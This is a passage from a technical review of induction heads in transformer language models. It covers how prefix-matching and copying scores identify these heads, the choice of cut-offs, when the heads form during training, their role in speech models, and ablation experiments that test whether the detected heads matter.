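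The weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary it was that same token. When they removed everything the head does except these two behaviours, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained on ordinary web text. The account does not explain exactly when the head activates or how strongly.

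The evidence linking copy suppression to repeated random tokens comes from a comparison of heads in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints. Among heads that lowered the copied token both on random tokens and in the name task, the strengths of the two effects were strongly correlated, and the GPT-2 small head ranked first on both. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, and they don't claim to understand the mechanism in larger models. Olsson and colleagues' heads may well work this way, but nobody has shown it for those models.

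It is less clear why training would produce such heads. One theory is that early heads copy too readily and suppressing heads form to correct them. Another is that suppressing heads reduce overconfidence. Removing the direct effect of the GPT-2 small head changed the model from overconfident to underconfident overall, but McDougall and colleagues caution that this could be a side effect.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the name task through Pythia's training and found an order of events that fits the first theory. Early on, copying heads promote the repeated name, and the 160-million-parameter model picks the correct name only 32% of the time. The head that will later suppress the repeated name still gives it less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, that head gives the name 85% of its attention, and accuracy is recovering. When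 they put the fully trained head's weights into the early model, accuracy rose to 69%. They note that the order could still come from the training data. They selected the head by its effect on names, not by a test on random tokens.

A scan should separately label heads with a high prefix-matching score and a clearly negative logit contribution. "Anti-induction head" is a common name for them, but *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses "anti-induction" for attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is what a duplicate-token head does.

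### Checking the scores against the weights

Both scores come from running the model on artificial input. Measures computed from the weights don't depend on the choice of input, so their agreement with the scores is useful evidence.

To test whether a head copies, Olsson and colleagues used the matrix that gives an attended token's effect on every logit through the head's OV circuit. The diagonal contains each token's effect on its own logit, and its sum equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. Dividing that sum by the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values gives 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. This ratio is the eigenvalue measure that tracked the copying score in small attention-only models.

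Wang and colleagues used a version of this check that works in a model with MLPs. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's OV matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the top five resulting logits. For the three heads that output the answer in the name task, the name was in the top five in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. To test for suppression, they repeated the check with the sign of the OV matrix reversed. The two heads that lowered the answer's logit scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

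For prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues calculated how strongly a head's QK circuit matches the current token against what previous-token heads have written. They measured how closely each head in the earlier layers behaves like a previous-token head. They then computed the matching matrix that runs through each of those heads, summed the matrices weighted by those measurements, and took the trace (the sum of the diagonal). A large positive trace means the head tends to match identical tokens. The trace tracked the prefix-matching score in the same small models, but it covers only the two-head circuit, so a head that finds its target another way could have a low trace and a high prefix-matching score.

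A newer measure, called ρ, needs neither an input nor a previous-token head. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, defines it for models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The attention score between two tokens then splits into a part that depends only on their content and a part that changes with the distance Δ between them. If G is the matrix for the first part and P(Δ) the matrix for the second, then

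ρ = average over Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖G‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. If ρ is zero, distance has no effect on the head's attention scores at any of those values. Induction heads match on content wherever it appears, so Bento expected them to have low ρ. The results for four models support this.

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads fall within |
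|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

Low ρ is not enough to identify an induction head. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the lowest 30% contains about 307 candidates for the ten heads being sought. Other heads that match on content, such as duplicate-token heads, should also have low ρ. The measure also ignores the OV circuit, so it can't distinguish copying from suppression. Bento calls low ρ "necessary but not sufficient" for induction, though the claim that it is necessary is based on a pattern in four models and doesn't follow from the mathematics. For now, ρ is best used to question a high prefix-matching score. If a head with a high score also has a high ρ, it is worth checking whether it attends at a fixed distance instead of matching tokens.

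### Fixed thresholds, percentiles and top-k lists

Heads in real models vary continuously on both scores, so any list of a model's induction heads depends on a cut-off. Published work uses several kinds of cut-off.

A fixed threshold counts every head above a set score. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.3 to compare ordinary language models with models that have a built-in copying component. At a total length of 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads and the modified ones had 4. Selecting the same number or share of heads in every model would have hidden this difference. A fixed threshold can also give a count of zero, which is correct for a one-layer model.

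The weakness of a fixed cut-off is that scores depend on how the test is set up. Longer sequences lower scores, so a cut-off of 0.3 could include a head in a 50-token test but exclude it in a 1,000-token one.

A percentile cut-off adapts to the scale of the scores, which helps most with copying measures such as the z-score, where there is no obvious cut-off. But it always selects the same share of heads, even in a model with no induction heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* applies a percentile within each layer, taking the top 2% of heads, with a minimum of one, to measure how concentrated the attention is. If used to identify induction heads, this rule would always select at least one from the first layer, where ordinary induction heads can't form.

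A top-k list takes the k highest-scoring heads. It suits experiments that remove heads to see what the model loses, because the researcher can compare k induction heads with k others. Fedorchenko and Alumäe draw their comparison heads at random from the same layers, outside the top k. If k is small, some of those may be induction heads that scored just too low for the list, which would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is. Bajaj and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding the 300 highest-scoring heads from their random comparison. They also remove progressively more heads, in order of score, so their results don't depend on a single value of k.

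*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) combines these ideas. It sorts the scores and finds the "elbow", the point where the curve bends most sharply, within the top 20% of heads. It selects heads down to the elbow or a score of 0.1, whichever comes first, but always includes every head above 0.3. If the elbow is at rank 18, with 14 heads above 0.1 and 6 above 0.3, the rule selects 14 heads. If the elbow is at rank 4 instead, the rule selects the 6 heads above 0.3. The rule handles differently shaped curves sensibly, but it has more settings to justify, and a reader can't easily tell which of them determined the result.

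For most scans of a single model, the easiest rule to interpret is a fixed threshold on the score from a stated two-copy recipe, plus a requirement that the head's logit contribution be clearly positive. Top-k lists are better for removal experiments.

### A worked case: the opinion heads

Chen and colleagues used both scores to try to rule out an explanation in their study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They identified ten "opinion heads" in the first 17 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they replaced the output of one of these heads with its output from a prompt without the user's opinion, the model moved back towards the correct answer.

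Induction was an obvious alternative explanation. In the basic prompt, the user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model's reply begins "I believe the answer is (". An ordinary induction head would match the repeated words and predict "B" without representing anyone's opinion.

Chen and colleagues classified a head as an induction head if it scored above the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads passed, but none of the ten opinion heads did. All ten scored about zero on copying.

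The count of seven heads depends heavily on the cut-off. A 90th-percentile cut-off would admit more heads, and a 99th-percentile cut-off would admit fewer. About 51 heads exceed the 95th percentile on each score, and if the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both by chance. The negative result depends much less on the cut-off, because heads that score zero on copying would fail any reasonable one.

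The result is also weak because the copying score measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. Chen and colleagues say that opinion heads write information that later layers must still turn into an answer. The induction heads in GPT-2 small similarly pass a signal to later heads. An opinion head would therefore score near zero on copying even if it found the opinion by prefix matching. The prefix-matching score is more relevant here, and Chen and colleagues report that it was not high either.

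A separate experiment is stronger evidence against token copying. Chen and colleagues replaced the letter with a description that shared no words with the answer, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen, so the opinion contained no answer token to copy. Eight of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same as before.

### Reporting how much the cut-off matters

The simplest way to show how much a result depends on the cut-off is to repeat the analysis at several cut-offs. With a two-copy test, a researcher might count heads at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then check whether the main conclusion holds at each. A plot of prefix matching against logit contribution for every head shows whether the selected heads are clearly separated from the rest or the cut-off divides heads with similar scores.

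*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports two cut-offs for the 384 heads of Pythia 410M, using a measure of how selectively each head responds to induction. Eleven heads had a selectivity of at least 50×, and eight of those had at least 100×. Removing all eleven reduced the model's accuracy on the induction test from 3.7% to zero, and removing only the eight reduced it to 0.1%, so the choice of cut-off hardly changes the conclusion.

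An earlier attempt in the same work used a different method to choose six heads, and removing them cut accuracy by only 43%. The drop was this small because the list was incomplete, but a reader could easily have concluded that induction matters less in this model than in a smaller one. One head was easy to miss because its strongest role was attending to the first token, with induction second. Removing that head alone halved the model's performance on the test. A scan that labels each head only by its highest score would have left it out.

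Fixing the rule before running any removal experiments also helps avoid the temptation to choose the cut-off that gives the largest effect. Publishing both scores for every head lets readers apply their own rule. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, that is a table of 1,024 rows.

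## Scanning many models and training checkpoints

The prefix-matching test needs so little computation that a researcher can run it on every head in dozens of models, or on every saved checkpoint of one model. Pythia, for example, has 154 checkpoints for each model size. Testing all 154 on 40 sequences of 101 tokens each takes about 620,000 tokens, less than a third of what a Pythia model processed in one training step. Downloading and loading the weights will usually take longer than the test.

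Nobody has to label the data, because the sequence itself determines where each token should attend. The main obstacle to scanning many models is that model families store their weights and attention patterns in different formats, so code written for one family may not run on another. TransformerLens and similar libraries load many families into a common format, so adding a supported model to a scan only requires changing the model name.

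### Scans across model families

Olsson and colleagues scored the heads of 34 transformers throughout training, using 200 snapshots of each small model and 14 or 15 of each full-scale one. Every model with more than one layer formed induction heads. These were Anthropic's own models, so the scan could not show whether other developers' models behave the same way.

Tom Lieberum searched GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of open models, and Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* covered about 40 open models. The Mosaic shows each model as a heatmap with a column for each layer and a row for each head. Each cell's colour shows the head's prefix-matching score. Nanda used EasyTransformer, an earlier version of TransformerLens, so readers could load any of the models by name and repeat the measurement. The Mosaic does not measure copying, so suppressing heads can look like induction heads.

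In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) released data on more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, displays the data in a viewer that Anthropic developed. Visitors can sort a model's heads by induction score and see where each one attends in real passages. Lin and Chanin used these features to find a head, among the 192 in Qwen3.5-0.8B, that helps the model repeat the species name "Glenea anticepunctata".

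Neuronpedia's induction scores come from natural text, so anyone who needs prefix-matching scores for these models still has to run the random-token test.

These scans show that the same behaviour recurs in models of very different sizes from many developers, but not that the same mechanism produces it. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, but the 34 models they scanned can't use it, because those models don't add positional information to the residual stream. GPT-2's induction heads may therefore work differently from those in the 34 models, yet a scan labels both the same way. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether information about the neighbouring position reaches the head through its keys or its queries.

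### Where in the model the heads are

Most published positions are for a few selected heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* chose one induction head and one previous-token head as the main examples in each of four Pythia models. The table counts layers from zero.

| Model | Number of layers | Layer of previous-token head | Layer of induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Pythia-31M | 6 | 3 | 4 |
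| Pythia-70M | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 5 |

In all four models, the previous-token head is one layer before the induction head, though the two-head circuit only requires it to be in some earlier layer. These positions are consistent with the circuit, but they don't show that these particular heads are connected.

Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small both have 12 layers, with strong induction heads about halfway through, in layer 5 of Pythia and layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2. In Olsson and colleagues' 40-layer model, the literal copying head is also about halfway through, at layer 21, but the translation head is at layer 7. Their paper puts the pattern-matching head at layer 8 in a table but at layer 26 in the text.

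Induction heads can therefore appear at a smaller fraction of total depth in a deep model than in a shallow one. This makes sense because the circuit needs only two layers, and there is no obvious reason for it to appear later in a deeper model. But the evidence for a trend with model size is weak. Olsson and colleagues picked their three heads to illustrate different behaviours, and the three smallest Pythia models differ in width but not in depth. A scan should cover every layer because the heads may not be near the middle.

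### The phase change

Scoring heads at successive checkpoints shows when induction heads form. In Olsson and colleagues' models with more than one layer, prefix-matching scores rose abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The large models were then 1% or 2% of the way through training. Olsson and colleagues call this window the phase change, by analogy with melting ice, because several other measurements changed sharply at the same time.

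One of these was in-context learning, measured by how much lower the model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, here in nats. Before the window, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The difference then stayed about the same for the rest of training, and it was similar in models of very different sizes.

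The overall loss curve also had a visible bump in this window, when the model briefly improved faster. Most new abilities are too narrow to visibly affect this curve because it averages over a huge number of predictions.

Predictions on individual tokens changed as induction would suggest. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at predicting "leys" in a repeated "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and an induction head would predict it again.

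Olsson and colleagues found nothing scheduled in the training settings that could explain when the change happened, and some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. The smeared-key experiment is stronger evidence because it modified the architecture, and the improvement then came earlier in models with two or more layers.

Still, the heads and the improvement could share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change may be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. The timing is also less precise for the full-scale models, because with only about 15 snapshots, changes that happen at different times can appear simultaneous. Removing heads from trained models tests the causal claim more directly.

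### Previous-token heads form first

If induction heads depend on previous-token heads, the previous-token heads should form first. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) describes this order in a two-layer attention-only model. The model first learns which tokens often follow each other, then longer common sequences. Previous-token heads develop next, followed by induction heads.

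*Mechanistic Data Attribution* studied each kind of head over the range of training steps in which it formed. In all four Pythia models, the range for the previous-token head ends before the range for the induction head. For Pythia-14M the two ranges end at about steps 1,200 and 2,000, and for Pythia-160M at about steps 700 and 800. The two-head circuit predicts this order, though it could also arise if previous-token heads were easier to learn.

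The two induction heads in the model of Wang, Hoogland and colleagues also specialised differently. The researchers estimated how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in each head's weights. On the general training data, the estimates for the two heads were almost the same by the end of training. On computer code, one head's estimate was clearly higher, and removing that head did the most damage to predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. A random-token scan would correctly identify both as induction heads but would not show this difference.

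### How far apart the checkpoints are

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked several kinds of heads through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens, close to the window Olsson and colleagues reported.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precise this date can be. Pythia has checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every thousand steps. With 2.1 million tokens per step, step 512 comes after 1.1 billion tokens, step 1,000 after 2.1 billion and step 2,000 after 4.2 billion. A head that formed at 1.3 billion tokens would first show up in the checkpoint at 2.1 billion. Other families are worse for this purpose. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the first OLMo checkpoint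 comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to see induction heads form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* avoided the problem by retraining the four smallest Pythia models and saving checkpoints much more often.

Tigges and colleagues also scored only some heads. They first found the parts of each model that matter for particular tasks, including the name task with John and Mary, then added up the induction scores of the heads in those parts. Their curves show when induction became available for those tasks, but omit any induction head that doesn't contribute to them.

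They also found that a head that performs a function at one checkpoint may do so only weakly later, while the model remains just as good at the task. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a similar shift after changing the training data of Pythia-160M, where one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose. In Pythia-14M, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1, and most scores moved in the same direction.

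When one head takes over induction from another during training, a researcher who follows only the first head could mistake the change for a loss of induction in the whole model. Plotting the highest score at each checkpoint, as Aoyama and colleagues do, avoids this mistake. It helps to plot every head's score as well, because the highest score doesn't show how many heads perform induction.

### Predicting when the heads appear

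The date of the phase change, measured in tokens, depends on how the model is trained. Aoyama and colleagues, who are at Georgetown University, trained small GPT-2-style models on 1 billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size (the number of sequences in each training step) and the context length. They fitted straight segments to the curve of the highest prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the point where induction heads emerge. The resulting formula is

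U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where U is the number of training steps before the heads emerge, B is the batch size, C is the context length in tokens and T is a constant of about 574,000. Each step processes B × C tokens, so the number of tokens before the heads emerge is

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

With bigger batches and longer contexts, induction heads therefore form after fewer steps but more tokens. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. For Pythia's batch of 1,024 and context of 2,048, it gives about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. The range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues found therefore doesn't hold for all batch sizes and context lengths.

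The formula predicts that the best head's score in Pythia starts to rise at 820 million tokens. This is compatible with Tigges and colleagues' later date of soon after 2 billion, because they added up the scores of several heads and had no checkpoints between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. This somewhat overstates how good the formula is, because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by batch size and context length, which both varied enormously between models. Even a poor prediction of the number of steps would produce a fairly high correlation.

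Aoyama and colleagues also found that model size did not help predict when induction heads emerge. Their smallest model had 50 million parameters, though, and the finding may not hold for very small models. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the score of Pythia-14M rose mainly between steps 1,200 and 2,000, whereas the range studied for Pythia-160M ended by step 800. Both models had the same batch size and context length.

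The formula also doesn't predict whether induction heads will form. They never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues suspected that such short passages contain too few repeated pairs of tokens, so they varied the share of training passages with a repeated pair while keeping batch size and context length fixed. No induction heads formed when the share was 30%. Above that, with more repetition, the score rose more steeply and ended higher.

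They conclude that repetition affects how fast the heads develop once they appear, but not when they appear. The evidence that it doesn't affect timing is weak. The correlation between repetition and the emergence point was fairly large (−0.64), but it did not reach statistical significance with only seven settings. It is still quite possible that repetition affects timing.

Experiments with partly or fully artificial data separated two properties of repetition: how often token pairs recur, and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second when it recurs. These two values largely determined whether induction heads formed. Other properties, such as whether tokens fall into categories and how uneven their frequencies are, mattered mainly in borderline cases.

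### Tracing the heads to training examples

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* looked for the individual training examples that promote an induction head. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too much compute, so the method estimates each example's effect from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter a quantity.

1. Define a probe, a number that measures how well the head does its job. For induction heads, the probe is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token on repeated random sequences.
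2. Calculate the gradient of the probe with respect to the head's own weights.
3. For each training example, calculate the gradient of the model's loss on that example with respect to the same weights.
4. Compare the two gradients, with a correction for how the loss curves around the current weights. An example gets a positive score if training on it would increase the probe.

For Pythia-14M, this produced a score for each of about a million examples. The top 10% accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Many of these were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and meaningless strings that repeat the same few characters.

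Since the scores are estimates, the next step was to retrain the models with different data. Removing the influence of the top-scoring examples delayed or weakened the induction head, and duplicating them made it form faster. Doing the same with randomly chosen examples had little effect. In both cases, the head eventually reached a similar score. Induction heads also continued to develop when the model learned from only 5% of its examples during this period. The repetitive examples therefore seem to speed up a process that most of the training data already promotes.

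Examples from well before the rise or after it worked about as well as examples from during it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* proposes that the effect of training accumulates gradually until it passes a threshold. This may help explain why the phase change is so abrupt even though the useful examples are spread evenly through training.

Repetition of short sequences is only part of what makes an example useful. In one comparison, the added examples matched the top-scoring ones in repeated two- and three-token sequences, subject area and predictability, but had a weaker effect. The method seems to detect something else, though it is not clear what. For two larger OLMo models, the top examples repeated templates and layouts more than exact tokens, but nobody retrained those models to check the effect of these examples.

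*Mechanistic Data Attribution* got worse results when it used prefix matching alone as its probe. This is probably because prefix matching measures only attention, which reflects the head's QK circuit, and a training example can also strengthen the head by improving its OV circuit.

Attention patterns alone seem good enough to tell when an induction head forms during training. In Pythia-14M, the head's prefix-matching score changed over training in nearly the same way as the drop in the correct token's logit when the head was removed. But studies of which training data produces an induction head should also measure the head's output.

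When changes to the data made the induction head form faster or more slowly, the model's in-context learning also improved faster or more slowly. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the simultaneous changes in Olsson and colleagues' curves, because the researchers deliberately changed the data. But highly repetitive examples could also promote other mechanisms that use context, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* acknowledges that hidden common causes remain possible.

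### From text to speech

Two studies from 2026 tested whether induction heads also matter when part of the input is speech. They chose their heads in different ways.

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of the text model Llama-2-7B further trained on a mixture of text and speech tokens. Each speech token represents 25 milliseconds of audio. The model had to read a sentence aloud after seeing a few written sentences paired with recordings.

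Pouw and colleagues measured prefix matching on the task prompts themselves, using whichever tokens recurred. They did this separately for speech and text and took the 50 highest-scoring heads for each. The two lists shared 25 heads.

Setting the output of either group of 50 heads to zero greatly reduced the model's ability to learn the task from examples, while removing 50 random heads had little effect. Removing only the 25 heads unique to the speech list did nearly as much damage as removing all 50. Removing the 25 unique to the text list did less, perhaps because the model has to produce speech in this task.

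Choosing heads on task prompts could favour heads that are active in the task for some other reason, so Pouw and colleagues also ran the standard test, with 50 random tokens appearing four times. Scores were distributed across heads much as they were on the task prompts, whether the tokens were text, speech or a mixture of the two. This suggests that the selected heads do match prefixes. The random heads are a weaker control because Pouw and colleagues did not match them to the selected heads by layer, so some of the difference between removing selected heads and removing random ones may come from which layers the heads were in.

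Fedorchenko and Alumäe addressed both problems in their work on speech recognition. They selected heads by prefix matching on only random text tokens and drew the comparison heads from the same layers. In their systems, a small trained network passes the output of a speech encoder to a language model with fixed weights, which writes the transcript. The language model was never trained on speech, so any of its heads that help to read the speech must have developed for text.

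An induction head could help with transcription because the transcript repeats the content of the speech before it. After the model writes a word, the head would match that word to the speech and attend to what comes next. The match cannot be exact, since the speech vectors only approximate the vectors for text tokens and each word spans several speech vectors.

Fedorchenko and Alumäe blocked the ten highest-scoring heads from attending to the speech and counted the errors in the transcripts. The heads could still attend to the rest of the input. The ranges in the table cover three separately trained versions of each system.

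| Language model | Word error rate, nothing blocked | Ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads from the same layers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6% | 7.1–8.3% | 3.3–3.6% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0% | 23.2–53.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4% | 3.9–5.5% | 3.1–3.4% |

The induction heads mattered in all three systems, but to very different degrees, partly because ten heads are about 5% of all the heads in Gemma and less than 2% in the other two. The Ministral system still transcribed most words correctly, so other heads must also be able to read the speech.

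The heads' attention was consistent with induction. For 64% to 76% of the tokens in the transcript, it peaked on the part of the speech that contained the word being written, compared with 45% to 56% for the heads with the most overall attention to speech.

Fedorchenko and Alumäe also tried strengthening induction heads to improve recognition in noisy recordings, where the systems tend to add words that nobody said. They multiplied the output of the top 3% of heads by 1.5. The average word error rate in noise fell from 41.9% to 39.9% with Llama and from 39.6% to 38.5% with Ministral, but rose from 66.9% to 67.4% with Gemma.

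## Testing by intervention whether the detected heads matter

A high prefix-matching score shows what a head does on repeated random tokens, but not whether the head is necessary for anything else the model does. Researchers test this by removing high-scoring heads and measuring what the model can no longer do. The speech studies described earlier used this approach, which has five steps.

1. Rank the heads by their score on repeated random tokens.
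2. Choose a task and a measure of success before looking at any results.
3. Remove the top-ranked heads, starting with a few and then adding more.
4. Remove equally many random heads from the same layers, and repeat this with several random draws.
5. Compare the damage.

Removing any heads does some damage, and removing random heads shows how much. The random heads should come from the same layers as the detected heads, because some layers matter more than others, whatever their heads do. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* takes equal numbers of top-scoring and random heads from every layer. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, choose random heads from the same layers as the detected heads they remove. If three of the detected heads are in layer 24, so are three of the random ones.

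### Ways to remove a head

Zero ablation replaces the vector that a head adds to the residual stream with zeros, which may be an unusual output for that head. Some heads add nearly the same vector whatever the text is, and later layers have adapted to it during training. Removing it can disrupt those layers even if the head carries no useful information.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only what varies between texts. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over 500 samples of 3,000 tokens each, built from general English sentences. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, averaged over prompts from their own tasks. An average over task prompts should cover many tasks, because an average over a single task could preserve information that identifies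 it.

Pattern-preserving ablation, which Olsson and colleagues used for their main results, runs the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern. In the second, the researcher sets one head's output to zero and forces all the heads to use the recorded patterns. This removes the head's effect on what later heads write but keeps its effect on where they attend. In the induction circuit, previous-token heads provide the information that determines where the induction head attends. Freezing the patterns preserves that attention, so a previous-token head can look unimportant even if induction depends on it.

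Attention knockout is more selective. It sets the attention score between chosen pairs of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so those weights become zero and the head's other weights grow to keep the sum at 1. A researcher can block only the positions that induction would pick, to test whether a head matters because of its induction pattern or something else it does.

The same ablation name can refer to different procedures. Bajaj and colleagues' mean ablation replaces the head's attention scores, rather than its output, with their average, so the head attends equally to every position. The head still writes a blend of all the input tokens, which could carry information to later layers about which words appeared but not their order. This did less damage than their zero ablation.

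### How removal can hide or exaggerate an effect

A model can have several heads that do the same job. Suppose three heads each add 8 to the correct token's logit, and the other 50,000 or so tokens have logits of zero. The correct token's probability is almost exactly 1 with all three heads, 0.994 with two and 0.06 with one. Each head would therefore look unimportant if it were removed alone, although the three together are essential.

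Backup heads can hide the effect of removing a head because they contribute more when another head is missing. Olsson and colleagues describe a simpler form of compensation. Before the model computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so removing one head's contribution can enlarge the contributions of similar heads. They also point out that a mechanism in an MLP might normally use two heads but work reasonably well with one. Removing heads in groups of increasing size makes backup heads less likely to hide an effect, though it can't rule out backups with low scores.

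A crude ablation can also make a head look more important than it is. Olsson and colleagues warn that removing a head may shift the typical input to an MLP and "break" some of its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role there. Ablating random heads for comparison helps reveal this damage, but not if the induction heads have larger constant outputs. Repeating the experiment with a different kind of ablation is a better check. Yin and Steinhardt repeated theirs, replacing the heads' outputs with zeros and with the outputs of other randomly chosen heads, and their main findings held.

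The measure of in-context learning can also mislead. When Olsson and colleagues removed heads other than induction heads, in-context learning often appeared to improve. This can happen because their measure is the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. Some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. If removing a head damages the general knowledge, early predictions get worse while later ones can still rely on the context, so the difference grows. It helps to report both losses as well as the difference.

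### Removing single heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues performed more than 50,000 ablations on small models with up to six layers. They removed one head at a time, at checkpoints throughout training, and measured the loss on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens each. In attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

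Ablations are easiest to interpret in attention-only models. Without attention heads, such a model's prediction depends only on the current token, so all of its in-context learning must come from the heads. When the attention patterns are frozen, the heads' contributions to the logits are also almost exactly additive. MLPs remove both advantages because they can combine the outputs of several heads in ways that no single ablation isolates.

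Some heads were exceptions. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head changed the model's predictions in much the same way as undoing the phase change. Olsson and colleagues could not explain either effect.

In "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", Olsson et al. ran no ablations on their full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test run takes more compute, so they estimate that the total compute grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. A model with a thousand times as many parameters would therefore take about ten thousand times as much compute to test.

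This gap shows in how Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence.

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

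The two "medium" grades in the bottom row are based on different kinds of evidence. Researchers have removed the heads from small models with MLPs and observed the effect, whereas the grade for large models is based on events that coincide during training and on similarities to smaller models.

### Pattern tasks in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova tested two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several solved examples of a task and then a new case. They ranked heads by prefix matching alone and used mean ablation on the top 1% and 3%, which is about 10 and 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads and about 23 and 69 of InternLM2's 2,304.

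Most of their tasks used artificial patterns with meaningless labels, so the models had to learn the labels from the examples. In the repetition task, a sequence such as "X H X H" is labeled "Foo" and a random sequence is labeled "Bar". In one of the word tasks, a fruit followed by an animal gets one label, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession gets the other. When the model has to label "mango shark", no fruit and animal pair in the examples contains "mango" or "shark", so the model can't look up an earlier pair with the same word.

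The table gives accuracy in per cent. The prompts contain 10 examples for the tasks with two labels, where guessing would score 50%, and 20 for those with four, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed | Induction pattern blocked in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 58.7 |
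| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 | 45.2 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 61.2 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 | 83.3 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 | 37.4 |

The induction heads matter for these tasks. Removing about ten of them lowered Llama's accuracy on the repetition task by 32 percentage points, compared with 5 points for random heads from the same layers. Removing heads in stages is useful, as the two-label word task shows. Removing 1% of the heads barely affected Llama's accuracy, but removing 3% lowered it by 30 points, which is what we would expect if the remaining induction heads can compensate for the first few removed.

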